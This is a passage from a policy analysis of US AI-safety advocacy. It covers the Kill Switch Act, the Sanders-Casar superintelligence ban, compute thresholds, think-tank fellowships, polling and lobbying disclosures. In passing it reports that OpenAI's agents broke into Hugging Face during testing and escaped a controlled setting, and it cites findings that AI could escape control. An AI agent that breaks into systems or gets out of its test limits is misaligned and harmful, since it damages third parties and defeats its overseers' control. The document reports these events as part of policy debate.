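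The fourth kind of incident is very broad. Read literally, it could include a shopping agent that pursued the wrong goal for a customer, although any order issued in response would have to be proportionate.

More seriously, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The government could argue that the test stopped being controlled when the agents got out, but OpenAI could argue that it was still controlled. It is also doubtful that the bill would cover a model that a company had not yet offered to customers.

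*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presented the bill as an answer to the break-in that Hugging Face announced. The bill's published text is time-stamped 13 July, three days before that announcement, which may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly.

The office's other example fits no better. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive because officials thought the safeguards on two Anthropic models were too weak to prevent a cyber catastrophe. The directive led to the models going offline. Lieu argues that Washington had to improvise with a trade rule that offered nothing between inaction and a complete shutdown. That is a good argument for graduated powers, but officials acted in June to prevent an incident, and the bill allows an emergency order only after one has occurred. Before an incident,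 the department could at most require companies to have graduated measures ready.

ARI, ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Washington-based AI Policy Network endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act. MIRI, PauseAI US, Encode and the Secure AI Project are not listed as supporters, which does not mean that they opposed it. ARI's announcement, MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, calls the bill a "commonsense safeguard".

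### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Far fewer organisations wanted to publicly endorse the bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The two sponsors announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it three weeks later as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

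Sanders and Casar changed the definition of superintelligence in their proposed ban. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition might have covered a product already on sale, because OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement and the company's president suggested that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The later definition, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires AI to exceed human performance across most domains, or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

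The bill would also pause work on existing kinds of advanced AI. The Standard reports that the House version generally covers systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, and companies could not deploy any they had not yet released. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, so its length would depend on how quickly a president filled the department's posts and Congress funded them.

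After that, a licensing system would require companies to get permission to develop an advanced model and a second approval to deploy it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for 10 years. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

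The bill's rule on "precursor" traits has drawn the most precise criticism. It would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six traits that could lead to superintelligence, including the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction, hack into computers, and automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that, according to the sponsors' press release, current models can already hack into computers and automate AI research.

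That criticism is hard to rebut, because either the press release is exaggerated or the bill would outlaw models that millions of people use. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, which is true of smaller systems but leaves open whether it would pause the leading ones.

The sponsors' release names no advocacy organisation as a supporter. Its endorsements came from individuals, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who stressed that he was not speaking for his employer. The Associated Press reported their statements and said the bill was unlikely to pass. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

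The bill's approach to other countries may be another difficulty for groups that want a treaty. It would stop American developers immediately and make it US policy to seek agreements abroad. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who has testified to the Senate about AI risk, found parts of the bill defensible but objected to a permanent, unilateral ban, which he expected to leave the United States behind. *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026), a hostile article on the conservative site RedState, quotes him at some length. Casar answered this kind of criticism by saying that no other industry gets to set its own limits according to its appetite for risk.

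By November Casar was proposing a smaller "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI designs better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. When asked how the ban would work, he referred to the larger bill, but according to Reason that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

### Modest and sweeping demands

The main argument for a modest demand is that it can become law, as the milder state bills did. Once it passes, later lawmakers can build on its definitions and reporting duties. Moran said he wanted "achievable policy". A modest demand can also attract a sponsor from each party, as the Kill Switch Act did. The ban began with two progressives, and opponents quickly treated it as a left-wing attack on American business.

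One argument for a sweeping demand is that a company could comply with a more modest law and still cause a disaster. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, publishing an honest safety plan before building it would not prevent that. ARI does not demand a ban, but it conceded much of this argument when it complained that SB 53 would let a company identify a catastrophic risk and do nothing. ControlAI adds that safety requires every possible developer to stop, which no reporting rule can achieve.

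What to ask for depends partly on how soon Congress will return to AI. An advocate who expects superintelligence in twenty years can start with incident reports and seek a stronger law as evidence accumulates. For one who expects it in three years, the first federal law may be the only one passed in time to matter, so a weak one could waste the opportunity. ARI's warning that Congress amends its laws slowly supports asking for a strong law first, but ARI's proposed remedy, an agency that can tighten the rules without a new law, is a compromise between the two approaches.

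Neither side has proved its case. Modest laws have passed, but that does not show they have made anyone safer. The ban remains in committee. It may have made a narrower ban easier to discuss, as supporters of bold demands would hope, but Casar proposed his skinny bill soon after the Democrats' election victory and in the same week as new evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Any of these could explain the timing.

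All pending federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and can change what they ask for. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the ban, wants it at the top of the Democratic agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Most contested bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the new Democratic majority will be four short.

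### The objection that the risks are speculative

Some critics reject a premise common to both modest and sweeping demands. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that nobody has a technical, scientific or legal test for superintelligence and that a ban would rest on "emotional speculation". He wants the authorities to enforce existing laws when an AI system commits fraud or breaks into a network, with narrow amendments where those laws fall short. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that a ban would also give up benefits such as faster medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026).

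This objection is strongest against the ban, which would impose a large and certain burden to prevent a harm that nobody has observed. It is weaker against less burdensome measures. Publishing a safety plan takes little effort, and a company that can already switch off its models would lose little if the law required that ability.

Existing law may also cover less than Raus suggests. Laws against hacking mostly punish people who meant to break in, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The lawsuit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology may show what the courts can do in such a case. Even a successful suit would come after the damage, and while that is tolerable if the damage is a stolen password, it isn't if the damage comes from an engineered virus.

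Defenders of regulation have evidence beyond thought experiments. ARI's memo cites developers' warnings that their models may pose catastrophic risks. It also cites a report commissioned by California's governor, which found growing evidence that AI could help novices with weapons and could escape control. The incidents of summer 2026, which included real break-ins, added to this evidence. But they do not show that a much more capable system would try to disempower humanity, and the case for a permanent ban depends on that claim.

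### Framing the danger

The groups also choose which danger to put first. In statements supporting the Kill Switch Act, five of them gave a wide range of reasons. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and promised that developers with good controls would win customers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute spoke of cyberattacks, biological weapons and American leadership. Brad Carson of ARI and Steinhauser both talked about keeping humans in control. Only Leahy mentioned extinction, in his last sentence, after national security.

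National security arguments appeal to Republicans and to officials who already handle dangerous technologies, but opponents can use them equally well. President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, argued that US security would suffer if the country surrendered its lead to China. A group that justifies a safety rule by the need to stay ahead has already accepted much of the argument against a pause.

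Child protection has a better record of producing laws, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Encode worked on. Senator Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, co-sponsors a bill to keep AI companions away from minors. Such laws win allies and public attention, but they do not regulate how frontier models are trained. ControlAI's rule against measures that do not address extinction risk would seem to exclude them.

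Arguments about jobs and living costs reach people who never think about superintelligence. The data-centre moratorium is meant to bring union jobs and protect people from higher electricity prices. Someone who supports it for those reasons may be satisfied once the jobs arrive and electricity bills stay flat.

Sanders leads with the risk of extinction and combines it with an attack on "AI oligarchs". To reach conservatives, he compares a treaty with China to Ronald Reagan's nuclear agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev. Some on the right accept the warning but still oppose his bill. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* agrees that AI capable of escaping human control would be a threat unlike almost any other, but objects to a cabinet department that could decide which systems may exist. It expects politicians to abuse that power.

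## Supplying research, bill text and expert staff

A demand such as "audit the largest developers" cannot become law until somebody decides which developers are large, what an auditor should look for and why the audits are worth the cost. Research groups try to answer these questions by giving lawmakers definitions, thresholds, evidence of harm and sometimes whole clauses for a bill.

Congressional offices need outside help with AI policy. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staff in AI policy, keeps meeting aides whose only instruction is "my boss wants to do something on AI". Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* traces this lack of expertise partly to the 1990s, when Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment. The office had produced some 750 reports in 23 years and cost $22 million a year when it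 closed. A newer team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, does some of the same work with just over 100 staff. AI companies fill much of the gap with briefings that suit their own interests. Nvidia, for example, employs many chip experts but earns money from sales that export rules would restrict.

### From a paper to a statute

The main requirement of California's SB 53, a published safety framework, is an example of an idea moving from research into law. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards under which developers would assess their models for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine them, follow standard deployment rules based on risk, and respond to new information about what the models could do.

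After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a working group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. An analysis written for the California Legislature describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out that report's recommendations. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how it assesses dangerous capabilities and what precautions it takes when a model crosses a danger threshold. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical text, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), but its penalties for repeat violations go up to $3 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million.

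SB 53 does not require regular examination by outsiders, which was part of the 2023 proposal. ARI includes this among its complaints about the bill. It is also uncertain how much the 2023 paper influenced anyone in Sacramento. The legislature's analysis links the bill to the governor's working group, but large developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so lawmakers could have copied the companies.

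### The 10²⁶ threshold

The same 2023 paper has an appendix on how regulators could define frontier AI. The usual method is to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, because more computing generally produces a more capable one. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required cloud companies to report very large clusters of chips, defined partly by a minimum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

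President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the order still set a precedent by showing that the government could run such a reporting system. S. 2938, the Senate bill on federal testing, uses the same computing threshold as the order. The European Union's AI Act and the Sanders-Casar ban use a threshold one-tenth as high.

Compute thresholds are popular because officials can specify them and developers can measure them. The California working group called them pragmatic compromises between what regulators want to catch and what they can measure. But a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the computing used to train frontier systems doubles about every six months, which amounts to 64-fold growth in three years. A threshold that once covered only the most advanced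 models therefore soon covers many ordinary ones. SB 1047 combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, which partly offsets this problem because the same money buys more computing each year.

Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in one design might need only 10²⁴ in another that does more work when people use it. A law that counts only training operations, with a threshold set for the first design, would miss the second. This weakness is more serious than the ageing problem because changing the threshold does not solve it.

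### Research bodies and the groups' own researchers

Some of the most influential research came from institutions that present themselves as independent. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, emailed out a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. Politico's article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* revealed the email that October. RAND said that the document was not yet final and that its rules prevented donors, including Open Philanthropy, from influencing its analysis.

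RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had informed new export controls and a "key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He presumably meant Executive Order 14110. Chief executives have reasons to claim credit in front of staff, but if Matheny was right, RAND had more influence on federal AI policy that year than most of the lobbying groups, which were just starting.

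The Center for a New American Security, another think tank with Open Philanthropy grants, takes no institutional positions on policy, but one of its researchers, Paul Scharre, has publicly advocated licensing.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, sent its president, Chris Painter, to testify at the Senate's September 2026 hearing on rogue AI. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, also testified. Zvi reprints an enthusiastic viewer's account, which says most of the senators already understood terms such as "misalignment", meaning that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. One senator asked whether Congress should simply ban recursive self-improvement. Answering that takes technical knowledge that a lobbyist may not have.

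Advocacy groups' own researchers usually start from the policy their group wants. MIRI's technical governance team drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). An international authority would monitor training runs above 10²² operations, and developers could use only methods from an approved list in those runs. The draft would also prohibit further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations. It leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to a future annex.

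Groups with similar demands have proposed very different limits on AI training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. MIRI's would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, while proposals by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute set the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. MIRI's limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which Biden's order required only a report. A congressional aide who consulted all three groups would therefore find that they disagree about whether models well below that reporting threshold are already too dangerous to train.

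ARI's policy staff work closer to existing legislation. In a memo on SB 53, they identified the statute's gaps and suggested a remedy for each. The memo is less ambitious than a treaty, but a congressional office can use it immediately.

### When research counts as lobbying

As a 501(c)(4), ARI need not worry about which of its memos count as lobbying, but MIRI and other charities must. Under the tax rules, "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research" does not count against a charity's lobbying allowance, and Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules* recommends that charities use this exemption to "maximize their advocacy while minimizing their lobbying expenses".

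A study that counts as "nonpartisan" here can still argue for a bill, provided it is full and fair. The eCFR regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* illustrates the limits with examples about pesticides.

| What the charity does | Does the exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| Publishes a report on the advantages and disadvantages of pesticides that concludes they need prompt regulation | Yes |
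| Publishes a full and fair study that supports a Senate bill and names undecided senators on the committee | Yes |
| Ends the same study by telling readers to write to those senators | No |
| Distributes a fact sheet on several bills that omits experiments pointing the other way | No |
| Broadcasts the case for restrictions on Thursday evening and the case against at 7 a.m. on Sunday | No |

A later campaign can make a report count as grassroots lobbying, for which a charity has only a small allowance. Suppose a charity spends $5,000 on a study for a lobbying campaign and leaves copies in its office. It then mails the study to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact their legislators. Both the study and the letter count as grassroots lobbying, although only study costs paid in the six months before the mailing are included. If the charity had first sent the study to universities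 and newspapers, as researchers normally do, only the mailing and the letter would have counted.

This rule favours separating research from campaigning. When an unrelated group uses a think tank's study in a campaign, the study counts as lobbying only if there is clear and convincing evidence that the think tank wrote it mainly for that purpose, including evidence that the two cooperated. A research body that works separately from campaigners therefore has a tax advantage as well as a better claim to independence.

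Supplying bill text is more likely to count as lobbying than supplying a study. Under the rules, a proposal is specific legislation even if no legislator has introduced it, so a charity that urges a senator to adopt its draft clause is usually lobbying. This applies even when the charity copied the clause from another state's law. Unsolicited testimony to a committee also counts as lobbying if it opposes a bill.

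Other kinds of drafting do not count as lobbying. A charity can suggest detailed rules to an agency implementing a law. It can also write a technical code for a profession, even if states later adopt it, as in the regulation's example of safety standards for electrical wiring. The same reasoning would probably apply to a nonprofit that developed safety tests for AI companies before any state required them.

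Under the lobbying rules, a treaty counts as legislation only once the president's representative begins to negotiate it. Until then, MIRI can apparently promote its draft treaty without using its lobbying allowance. Asking Congress to pass a bill or resolution in favour of the treaty would use some of that allowance.

### Fellows in Congress and federal agencies

An office can make better use of research if someone on the staff understands it. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of experts who work in Congress or federal agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service uses the law to place specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. It gives them several weeks of part-time training, introduces them to possible host offices and pays them for up to two years, while the office directs their work.

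Politico's 2023 article made the programme controversial. It reported that Open Philanthropy had in effect created Horizon and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. Another fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing law.

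Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that a focus on distant catastrophes would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would protect the largest companies from competition. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought it was a conflict of interest for Open Philanthropy's fellows to help write AI laws, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

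Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation had not been actively involved in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while it was paying them. He also argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and help smaller competitors. The companies disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman had asked Congress for it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

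Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their views on AI risk. This was hard to accept fully, because Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also welcomed ideological diversity.

In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot added that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes, and he described Open Philanthropy as one of several planned funders. But the Washington Examiner reports that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon spent only $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Even if the gift was meant to last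 several years, it made Horizon heavily dependent on one couple.

The evidence that fellows steer legislation is mostly circumstantial. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Some fellows have published essays against strict regulation and against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. But a donor could still have influence without instructing fellows if the selection process tends to favour people who already share its concerns, and nobody outside Horizon can easily check whether it does.

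The programme has grown since the article. In early 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported more than 80 placements since 2022 and was preparing 35 more fellows, its largest group so far. Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023. The 2027 programme offers $130,000, or at least $190,000 for senior fellows, a new category, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). More than 90% of former fellows have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government, so the programme's influence probably comes more from their later careers than from the fellowships.

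Many of the Horizon fellows in these totals go to think tanks or federal agencies rather than Congress. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. TechCongress, an older programme without the same focus on AI, has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also runs a fellowship (IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*).

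Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, considers privately funded fellowships broadly useful but asks why Congress does not hire the experts itself. Zwetsloot largely agreed in 2023, saying that the government needed permanent expertise and that he hoped such programmes would become unnecessary. Congress can hire its own experts, but voters tend to believe it already has too many staff.

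### What polls can show

Polls give lawmakers a different kind of evidence, about what the public will support. In September 2026, the pollster David Shor found that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". The wording makes it easy to agree, because someone who sees only a small chance of disaster could reasonably call it somewhat likely that AI *could* pose a threat. AI was only a middling concern when Shor ranked issues by their importance to voters. Advocates and their opponents can therefore both quote Shor accurately to a senator by choosing different results.

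Questions about regulation vary in a similar way. The Pew Research Center found that 58% of adults were concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A national poll that the betting site Polymarket publicised in the autumn found that nearly 80% favoured slowing or stopping AI development. Pew's question makes people think about the government, which many distrust. The phrase "slowing or stopping" does not specify who would do it or what the drawbacks would be. It also combines two demands, so the figure includes people who want only a modest slowdown, yet PauseAI US could quote it in favour of a halt.

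Wording may not explain the whole gap of about 20 points, because the Los Angeles Times cited the Pew figure in February, before the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation. A proper test of the wording's effect would put the two questions to randomly chosen halves of the same sample. Shor tested one counterargument by reminding voters of the risk from China, and large majorities in both parties still supported immediate government action. That is better evidence for the safety groups than answers to a simple question about danger, though "action" could mean anything from a reporting rule to a ban.

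## Lobbying members of Congress

A small group usually starts by lobbying an aide. In most congressional offices, one aide handles technology along with several other subjects and largely decides which outside requests the member sees. The lobbyist asks for a short meeting, explains the problem, makes one request and keeps writing until the office answers. The lobbyist may ask the member to cosponsor a bill, which means publicly adding their name to it, or to offer an amendment. Once several offices are interested, groups often send a joint letter to the party leaders, who control what reaches a vote.

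To lobby members of Congress, ARI pays people who used to run congressional offices, while ControlAI tries to brief as many offices as it can about the risk of human extinction.

### Committees, amendments and joint letters

A bill rarely advances unless the right committee takes it up. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules on catastrophic risk went separately to the Energy and Commerce Committee, as the FRONTIER Act, and were still waiting for a hearing. Winning over the whole Science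 Committee would have given a lobbyist little influence over those rules.

A group can avoid some of this delay by attaching its proposal to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation act. In 2025, Encode lobbied on two provisions of the Senate's version. One concerned a Pentagon research programme on reliable AI, and the other would have added safeguards against weapons of mass destruction to some military purchasing rules. In November 2026, lawmakers were trying to add chip export controls to the next defence act. Lau and colleagues report that Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries supported the idea.

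Amendments that add AI rules to a defence act will matter more in the new Congress because President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and a president is usually more reluctant to veto a defence act than a bill about AI alone. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, a podcast host who wants strong AI laws, points out that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, its supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

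Joint letters are cheap to sign, so they say more about who agrees than about how much anyone cares. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for three things:

- safety standards that the government sets and enforces
- compulsory independent evaluations of advanced models
- a federal law that leaves states free to go further

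The letter's signers included Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the Secure AI Project. Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed, which made it harder to dismiss the letter as the work of one movement. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, signed as an individual. ControlAI did not sign, although the letter called the risks "plausibly existential".

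Two weeks later, the White House reached a deal with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta. The companies promised internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The letter had warned that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow.

### ARI's former congressional staff

ARI's first in-house lobbyists had worked in the Senate. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam, a former chief economist of the Senate's homeland security committee. ARI also hired outside firms, whose lobbyists included Patrick Hayes, a former chief of staff to Senator Joe Manchin, and Lisa Kountoupes, a former White House liaison to the House.

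In November 2025, ARI hired another firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies. According to the firm's *Lobbying Registration*, its two lobbyists, Jonathan Hale and Narda Jones, had both worked for Senator Maria Cantwell and for the Senate Commerce Committee, where she is the senior Democrat. That committee handles much of the Senate's AI legislation. The registration contradicts Legis1, which reported that the two had no congressional experience and concluded that ARI was betting on technical expertise instead of connections.

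Most of the senators in these biographies were Democrats when the lobbyists worked for them. Those connections were probably less useful while Republicans ran both chambers but will be more useful from January.

A good outside firm can also get its client into meetings that a new nonprofit would struggle to get into. Paul Stimers of the law firm Holland & Knight told Bloomberg Government (*AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, 2025) that he attended a discussion with Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates while working for the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry. Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young had convened the discussion. Holland & Knight also represents Waymo, the self-driving car company, so a nonprofit that hires such a firm may share it with businesses the nonprofit wants regulated.

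At least one other safety group hires insiders, as ARI does. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, whose wording matches the AI Policy Network's filings, lists seven lobbyists, including two former congressmen, Chris Stewart and Anderson Ferguson, and a former aide to Nancy Pelosi and Chuck Schumer. Its subjects range from funding for the federal AI standards centre to "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence", so a group can hire insiders and still talk about catastrophe.

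### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI began briefing Congress in mid-2025. By March 2026, it had reached more than 90 of the 535 congressional offices, or about one in six, according to Andrea Miotti (2026), who leads the group. By June, ControlAI counted more than 100 briefings for members and staff. Across all the countries where it works, the group has briefed 279 lawmakers, with a team that had fewer than 15 people in 2025.

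These figures measure effort, with a briefing for a junior aide counting as much as one for a senator. The American totals don't include how many members later took action. The Center for AI Policy had held roughly four times as many meetings when it ran out of money.

ControlAI tried conventional lobbying before it narrowed its work to extinction risk. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI* shows that the group hired outside lobbyists, including a former aide to John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, to work on three bills about deepfakes and AI fraud. The group has employed its own registered lobbyists in the United States since July 2025 and hired an outside lobbyist in March 2026, so it differs from ARI partly in degree.

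ControlAI's most detailed lessons come from Britain, where García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes starting with politicians already interested in AI. That was slow, so the adviser began writing to politicians with no previous contact, and more of them than expected agreed to a 45-minute briefing. Repeated reminders annoyed nobody, and some recipients were grateful. At the end of each meeting, the adviser asked which colleague to see next.

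More than 80% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One aide thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. When told that AI might kill everyone, such people are likely to ask how, and an unknown adviser has little authority to answer. García Martínez therefore started with the 2023 statement in which leading scientists and the heads of AI companies called extinction from AI a global priority. The politicians read the list of signatories before hearing any argument. Some suspected that the executives were promoting their own products. García Martínez replied that scientists with no such interest had also signed, and that some employees had risked large sums of money to speak out.

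The adviser also learned not to trust compliments, because British politicians rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. ControlAI instead looked at what they did next, such as arranging an introduction or offering to host an event. The clearest test was whether they agreed to support its campaign publicly when asked. One in three did, although people had told the group at the outset that no lawmaker would accept a statement mentioning extinction. Miotti later put the British figure at about one in two.

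The same share of Congress would probably not agree. About two-thirds of the people García Martínez briefed sat in the House of Lords, whose members never face an election, or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which cannot make AI law for the whole country. Supporting a campaign statement carries little political risk for them. A member of Congress who cosponsors a ban has to defend it against well-funded opponents, and usually has more staff who can raise objections first. The advice on reminders, introductions and plain language probably applies to Congress better than the success rate does.

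### Whether donors get better access

Campaign donors may get meetings more easily than other people, but it is hard to tell from ordinary data whether their donations are the reason. Donors also tend to know more people and care more about politics, and may already agree with the politicians they support. Kalla and Broockman used a randomised experiment to isolate the effect of donating in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*.

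CREDO, a progressive campaign group, asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its members who lived in their districts and had donated to political campaigns. Each request was randomly assigned to describe these members either as donors or only as constituents, so any difference in how the two groups of offices responded should come from that description.

In one study, 2.4% of congressional offices made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available when they thought they were meeting ordinary constituents, compared with 12.5% when they knew the visitors were donors, according to a press account on Election Law Blog. The researchers found that donors got access to senior officials more broadly three to four times as often as constituents did.

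Judging by the percentages, about eight meetings in one group and three in the other were at the highest level, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. Kalla and Broockman measured access rather than votes, and a lawmaker can meet a donor and still vote against what the donor wants. But the effect did not depend on great wealth. Scholars Strategy Network notes that the visitors were ordinary people whom the offices did not already know, and suggests that large donors probably get even better access.

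A later experiment in local government detected no such advantage for donors. For *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public-records requests to municipalities in five states. The result is weak evidence against the congressional finding, because cities are generally required by law to answer records requests, while senators are not required to meet constituents.

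The CREDO result suggests that AI safety groups are at a disadvantage when they request briefings from congressional offices that don't know them. The AI Policy Network may have an advantage because one of its lobbyists, Stewart, also co-founded Public First Action, and an office that receives his request probably knows how much that group can spend on elections.

### How to read a disclosure report

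Firms that lobby for clients and organisations that employ their own lobbyists file federal lobbying reports every three months. Firms report their income from each client, while organisations report their lobbying expenses, and both round to the nearest $10,000. The report that Encode AI (2025) filed for the second quarter of 2025 is a short example.

| Part of the form | What Encode reported |
|---|---|
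| Expenses | $50,000 |
| Accounting method | A, the definitions in the lobbying law |
| Issue codes | Defence, government issues, law enforcement, science and technology |
| Named bills | The Senate defence bill, the budget bill H.R. 1 and the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| Bodies contacted | House, Senate and the Pentagon's research agency |
| Lobbyists | Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, with no former government posts listed |

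The $50,000 covers everything in the report, so it doesn't show how much Encode spent on the defence bill. Congress.wiki divides each filing's total equally among its issues, which is convenient but arbitrary. Counting mentions would also exaggerate how many subjects Encode worked on, because it listed H.R. 1 and the TAKE IT DOWN Act under two codes each.

Lobbyists don't have to say on the disclosure form whether they support a bill. Encode supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act and fought the part of H.R. 1 that would have blocked state AI laws, but its entries for the two bills look much the same.

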